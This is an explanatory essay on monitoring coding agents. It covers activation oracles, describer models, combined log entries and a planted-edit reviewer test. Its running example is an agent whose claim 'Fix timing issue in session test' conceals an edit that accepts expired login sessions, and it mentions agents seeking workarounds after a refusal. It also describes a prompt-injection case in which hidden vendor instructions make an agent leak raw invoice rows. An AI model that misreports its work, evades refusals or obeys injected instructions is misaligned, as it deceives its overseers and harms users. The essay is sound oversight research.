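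Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that a language model given only the text could match or beat methods that used activations. So success on many of the usual tests doesn't show that a method has extracted any information beyond what is in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably do well on the tests they used to track training.

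The oracle's answers may also come from its own weights rather than from the activations it receives. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum version of the work on safety questions, describes an experiment with facts that a Qwen model had learned to withhold. The oracle was built from Qwen, so its weights held those facts too. It answered more readily when it received no activations.

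The best evidence that oracles do read activations comes from questions whose answers are not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, then gave them only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained version. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so they must have got at least some of the answers from the activations. The secret-word results support the same conclusion.

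Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle and a model that read only the text why another model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and graded the answers out of 5. The oracle scored 1.26 with the activations for only the last token and 2.10 with those for the last 50, which was higher than the text-only model's score. They say that in many settings a person could reach the same insight by reading the chain of thought.

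These methods can report information that isn't in the text, but any particular sentence they produce might still be a guess. An overseer can check by putting the same question to the oracle with the activations, to the oracle without them, and to a language model that sees only the text. If all three give the same answer, the activations probably added nothing. In that case, a describer model that reads the diff would be a simpler way to describe what an edit did, and cheaper to run.

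The descriptions might omit some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that models encode some things in a form they can't express in words. *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, a July 2026 paper cited in *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), makes a related claim in its title. In theories of the human mind, a global workspace is a limited store of information that many separate processes can use. If a model works in a similar way, its descriptions might cover what is in the workspace but omit other processes that affected the action.

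### How much cooperation is left?

The agent doesn't write these descriptions, so it can't simply choose to leave something out, but its own account can still influence them. If the agent has just written "Fix timing issue in session test", its later activations are likely to encode that phrase, and a verbalizer may repeat it. The description would then rely partly on the agent's account, even though the verbalizer wasn't given the agent's messages. Taking the activations from a tool call that isn't preceded by reasoning would reduce this risk, but the agent's earlier messages would still affect them.

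The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the agent's own model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it may report honestly even if the agent wouldn't, because its training rewards a complete account of each vector. That seems plausible, but the results on inherited blind spots show that a copy can learn to leave things out. Sarfati's probe avoids this problem because it is a weighted sum, not a language model, and its labels came from file hashes.

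Even a perfect reading of the activations would show only what the model represents. If the agent thinks a timeout of 3000 means three seconds, its activations may reflect that belief, although the real timeout is 50 minutes. If it never considered who else might use a library computer, its activations may contain nothing about stolen sessions. Activations are better evidence of what the agent believed and intended than of what its edit did.

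### Who can use these methods?

Anyone can run an open-weight model and record its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for several such models, and Karvonen and colleagues have released oracles. For a closed model such as Claude, only the developer and those it gives access can record activations. A company that rents a closed model could ask the provider to run a probe and supply the scores, but would then be relying on the provider's report about its own product.

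Probes take little enough compute to run on every action. Autoencoders take much more, because they write about 500 tokens for each vector. Describing one vector for each of 2,000 actions a day would take about a million tokens, which is feasible, but checking whether claims recur across 10 neighbouring tokens would take 10 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes activations from at most 2,048 tokens of a transcript. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were millions of tokens long, so someone would first have to decide which few moments to examine.

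## What could a combined log entry look like, and how would one test it?

Program analysis, describer models and the agent itself tend to get different things wrong, so a log could store all their results side by side. This is one possible entry for the session edit:

```
User's request    Make the failing session test pass.
Recorded event    entry 41, str_replace, completed
                  auth/session.py  9c41 -> 5e07, no other file changed
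Diff              1 line removed, 2 added (open stored copy)
Computed facts    Before: rejects a login session that expired 1 day ago.
                  Now: accepts it. (4 sessions tested)
                  Can affect the account and change-password pages.
Description       Accepts login sessions for 30 days after they expire.
                  changed lines: 1, 2, 3; other code used: require_login
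Agent's claim     "Fix timing issue in session test"
Flags             Claim mentions a test, but no test file changed.
                  Claim omits a tested change in behaviour.
```

The harness fills in the request, the recorded event and the diff. Program analysis supplies the computed facts, and a describer model writes the description without receiving the agent's messages. The agent's words appear only as a claim, as in the Intel system that separates claims from evidence. Someone scanning a day's log would see only the description and any flags, but could open the full entry.

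If a field is empty, the entry should give the reason, so that readers can distinguish "not tested", which is no evidence that an edit is harmless, from "no difference in 4 tests", which is weak evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes this distinction when checking an agent's actions before a person approves them. The program classifies each proposed action as allowed, a violation or unknown, where "unknown" means that evidence is missing. The approval screen never uses the agent's account, and it quotes the user's original restriction word for word so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. That is also a good reason to include the user's request in a log entry.

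In their main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. To catch this, the program keeps a list of sources for every file, and a new file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to make it. The screen can show that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Without these links, the program's detection rate for violations that build up over several steps fell from 86% to 60%. The computed facts for any action that sends a file should therefore include where the file's contents came from.

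### When the fields disagree

Each pair of fields offers a different check:

| Fields | Example of a disagreement | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and recorded event | The claim mentions a test, but no test file changed. | A simple rule |
| Description and computed facts | The description calls the edit a rename, but the two versions behave differently. | A rule or a language model |
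| Description and claim | Only the description includes the 30 days. | A language model |
| Description and request | The request was about a test, but the edit changes who can log in. | A language model, then a person |

A language model could make these comparisons by meaning. Counting shared words wouldn't work, because a false sentence can share most of its words with a true one. The model would need a rule for omissions, since every short sentence leaves something out. A sensible rule might be to flag an omission only if the missing effect is a tested change in behaviour or falls outside the request.

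Some evidence suggests that disagreement is a useful signal. In the pull requests that Gong and colleagues studied, those with a strong mismatch between description and code took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 for the others. Projects also accepted a smaller share of them, even after the researchers adjusted for the agent and for the size and type of the change. If 1.7% of a day's 2,000 edits had a strong mismatch, a reviewer would have 34 to look at.

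Agreement between the agent's claim and the description is much weaker evidence. Suppose each makes 10% of harmful edits sound harmless. If their errors are independent, both will do so for only 1% of harmful edits. If the same misleading comment in the code causes both errors, the figure stays at 10%, so the second source adds nothing.

Language models respond to such text. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) placed different wording beside code and asked models whether the code was vulnerable. Every model detected fewer vulnerabilities with favourable framing than with neutral text, and more when the wording suggested a violation.

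The claim and the description can also agree about an edit that the programmer didn't want, so the comparison with the request matters most.

The model that makes these comparisons probably shouldn't receive the agent's full reasoning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that giving language-model overseers a detailed trace of another model's work reduced the share of errors they missed from 1.4% to 0%, but raised their false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of correct and flawed items, the trace is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Flawed edits are usually much less common than correct ones, which raises that threshold. If 10 of 2,000 edits were flawed and the rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to be about 3,000 times as bad. The paper suggests removing or summarising the trace, or having one model check the trace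 and another judge the output.

### Which actions to describe, and when

It seems best to describe every change in the log but ask for approval of only some, since a description doesn't have to interrupt anyone. If the log described only risky edits, a rule would have to identify them first, and it could easily miss a configuration value changing from 0 to 30, which keeps expired sessions open.

Asking users to approve every action can make them less careful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt showed only a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, and not its effect on files. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks about every action can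 be less safe than one that asks about fewer, because reviewers tire.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some entirely. Another option, recommended by *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the user the whole batch as one diff. The diff could reveal the combined effect of edits that look harmless separately, provided they fall in the same batch.

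Changes to agents' instruction files probably need a person's attention even if the wording looks harmless. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) collected 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised about such files, and the strongest AI reviewers found only 1.3% to 3.9% of them.

A description can help someone stop an action only if it is written beforehand, when the actual changes to files aren't yet available. Ordinary edits are easy to reverse, so they can be described afterwards, but emails, payments and deletions need to be described beforehand. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a check after a payment or a sent message comes too late, and only 6 of the 63 public sources they reviewed clearly showed where such checks were placed.

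Hossain and colleagues also let their program block any action it classified as a violation or unknown, without consulting a person or a language model. They tested it with 120 attacks on each of two agents. The number of successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The check took a median of 24 milliseconds. Both agents ran on small models with 8 billion parameters, in tests the researchers had designed.

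The log should also keep refused requests. Agents often look for a workaround after a refusal, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. If a user refuses an edit and the agent then makes the same change with a script, the log should link the two entries.

### What a description costs

Suppose the describer model receives 4,000 tokens (500 of instructions, 500 of diff, and 3,000 of surrounding code and computed facts) and writes 150. With a small model priced at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the cost would be:

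```
input     4,000 × $1 / 1,000,000  =  $0.00400
output      150 × $5 / 1,000,000  =  $0.00075
total per edit                    =  $0.00475
```

For 2,000 edits, that is $9.50 a day, or $19 with a second call of the same size to check the claims. The earlier estimate, scaled up from Qwen's figure for short labels, was about $40, so both are rough. The prices here are assumptions, and a provider's current list prices would give a more accurate figure. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, and the provider charged for them as output, the cost per edit would roughly double.

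A person's time is still more expensive. If a programmer costs $60 an hour, five seconds spent reading one line costs about 8 cents, or 17 times as much as writing it. So a better model would be worth paying for if its descriptions saved the reader even a second or two.

### Keeping secrets out of the log

Khan and K S found apparent passwords or access keys in 1,326 of 102,233 raw records from the Intel sessions, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Only about half of these 1,326 records came from the agent's messages. The rest came from tool arguments (628) and the user's prompts (44). The combined entry draws on all three sources. Some matches may be false alarms, since only 208 were high-confidence matches for a known type of access token.

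Their own log stores hashes and selected details instead of content. It is a fifth the size of the raw transcripts and contains no detected secrets. But without the content, nobody can describe an edit later or recheck a description.

A compromise would be to describe each edit while its content is still available, then keep the description and hashes permanently. Whoever runs the log would keep the content in a separate, encrypted store for a limited time, and would have to decide how long.

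The harness should also replace secrets with placeholders before it sends anything to the describer model. The placeholders need numbers, such as `SECRET_1` and `SECRET_2`, or an edit that replaces one password with another will look like no change. An ordinary hash doesn't protect a short secret. If an edit changes only a four-digit code, someone who knows the rest of the file can hash all 10,000 possible versions and see which one matches. A keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, prevents this.

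### A test with planted edits

To find out whether the combined entry helps, researchers could hide known out-of-scope edits among ordinary ones and see which ones reviewers catch:

1. Collect ordinary edits from real agent sessions and have programmers confirm that they were within the task.
2. Plant out-of-scope edits, each paired with a harmless edit of similar size to the same file, like the edits with `GRACE` and `expiry`. Otherwise reviewers could do well just by distrusting everything under `auth/`.
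3. Use a real agent's claims and a real describer model's descriptions, including their mistakes. Perfect descriptions written by the researchers would make the entry look better than it is.
4. Randomly assign each reviewer to one version of the log: mechanical labels only, labels with the agent's claims, labels with independent descriptions, or the full entry. Every version links to the diff.
5. Ask reviewers to mark each entry they would investigate. Measure the share of planted edits they mark (detection), the share of ordinary edits they mark (false alarms) and how long they take.

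Every edit should appear in every version across the reviewers, so that no version gets the easier edits. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment on code review, used a similar design, labeling the same pieces of code "AI-generated" for some participants but not others.

Getting realistic claims for the planted edits is harder. If researchers tell an agent to make an unwanted edit, it may describe the edit differently from an agent that made the same edit by mistake. Researchers could avoid this by using unwanted edits from real sessions, but they would have to find enough of them.

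Other outcomes matter besides detection. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, recommends also measuring mental load, the quality of the person's intervention and how well the system recovers. For example, a reviewer might notice the 30 days but respond badly by rejecting every session.

### How many edits the test needs

Suppose reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted edits. The detection rate is 90%, but the true rate is uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion from a small sample, is:

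```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1-p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is 0.9, n is 20 and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 70% to 97%. If reviewers using another version caught 14 of 20, the interval for that version would be 48% to 85%. The two intervals overlap so much that the test couldn't show which version was better.

With 180 of 200 caught, the interval would narrow to about 85% to 93%. Researchers would need about 200 planted edits per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 90% and 80%.

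That calculation treats every decision as independent, but decisions by the same reviewer are likely to be correlated, since a careless reviewer will miss several edits. If each reviewer saw 10 planted edits and the correlation were 0.1, each version would need 1.9 times as many decisions, or about 380 from 38 reviewers.

Keeping the planted edits rare makes the test longer. If they made up 1% of the log, each reviewer would have to read 1,000 entries to see 10 of them. At five seconds an entry, this would take about 83 minutes. Researchers could plant more edits to save time, but the reviewers might then become more suspicious than they would be at work.

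### What experiments with reviewers have found

The closest experiment to this test is the user study by Hossain and colleagues. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent, half of which were unsafe. Each person used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total:

| What the screen contained | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
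|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two screens contained the same facts, but only one stated the consequence in a sentence. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with that sentence, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so it's still unclear whether the sentence helped. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each of these two screens.

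If 10 of 2,000 actions were unsafe, then at these rates even reviewers using the best screen would approve two or three of the unsafe ones and refuse about 280 legitimate ones. At 33 seconds each, all 2,000 decisions would take more than 18 hours.

In the session example, the programmer has a passing test as well as a log. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people supervising a coding agent in a similar situation. Some of the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the available checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed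 it.

A recent failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a planted-edit test should vary the order and spacing of its edits.

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 people an agent's answers to check, using either its ordinary trace or a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary trace, and the researchers found no meaningful effect on accuracy. When participants found an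 error, they found it faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

The new interface relied on the agent's account, so it showed a green check mark beside a requirement even when the trace contained a false claim that the agent had met it. An independent description might avoid that error, but it could introduce others and make people just as confident in them.

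In the same team's earlier study of summaries, people detected 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the displays, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result supports describing what an edit does instead of how the agent made it.

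Flags could also draw attention away from the rest of the log. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 29 developers reviewed 12 small programs containing a total of 48 planted problems. Developers who started from a review by ChatGPT kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but did not find more of the serious ones. Even developers given a review that identified every planted problem saved no time, because they still had to check each comment.

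People may like such help anyway. In a field experiment at the software company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred an AI review up front to one on request, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But in a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers often worried that relying on AI made reviews shallower.

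*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking. In practice, many reviewers may never open the full log entry, so the test should record how often they do.

### The parts that nobody has tested

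These experiments cover several parts of the proposed test. Hossain and colleagues varied the information on the screen and measured unsafe approvals, refusals and time. Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in code that passed its checks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a simulated agent that went beyond the user's request, but it compared permission rules, not descriptions.

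None of these studies had people scan a long log in which unwanted edits were rare, and none compared an agent's claims with a describer model's independent descriptions of the same edits. The participants also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than they would be at the end of a working day.

The most important missing experiment would test how reviewers respond to wrong descriptions. Hossain and colleagues call it a necessary next study, because a confident but false summary could cause the overreliance that their screen is meant to prevent. For the session edit, researchers could show one group of reviewers the description "Gives the expiry time a name" above a computed fact that the code now accepts expired sessions, and show another group the same entry without the computed fact. Comparing the two groups would show whether reviewers use the other fields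 to catch a false description or just believe it.
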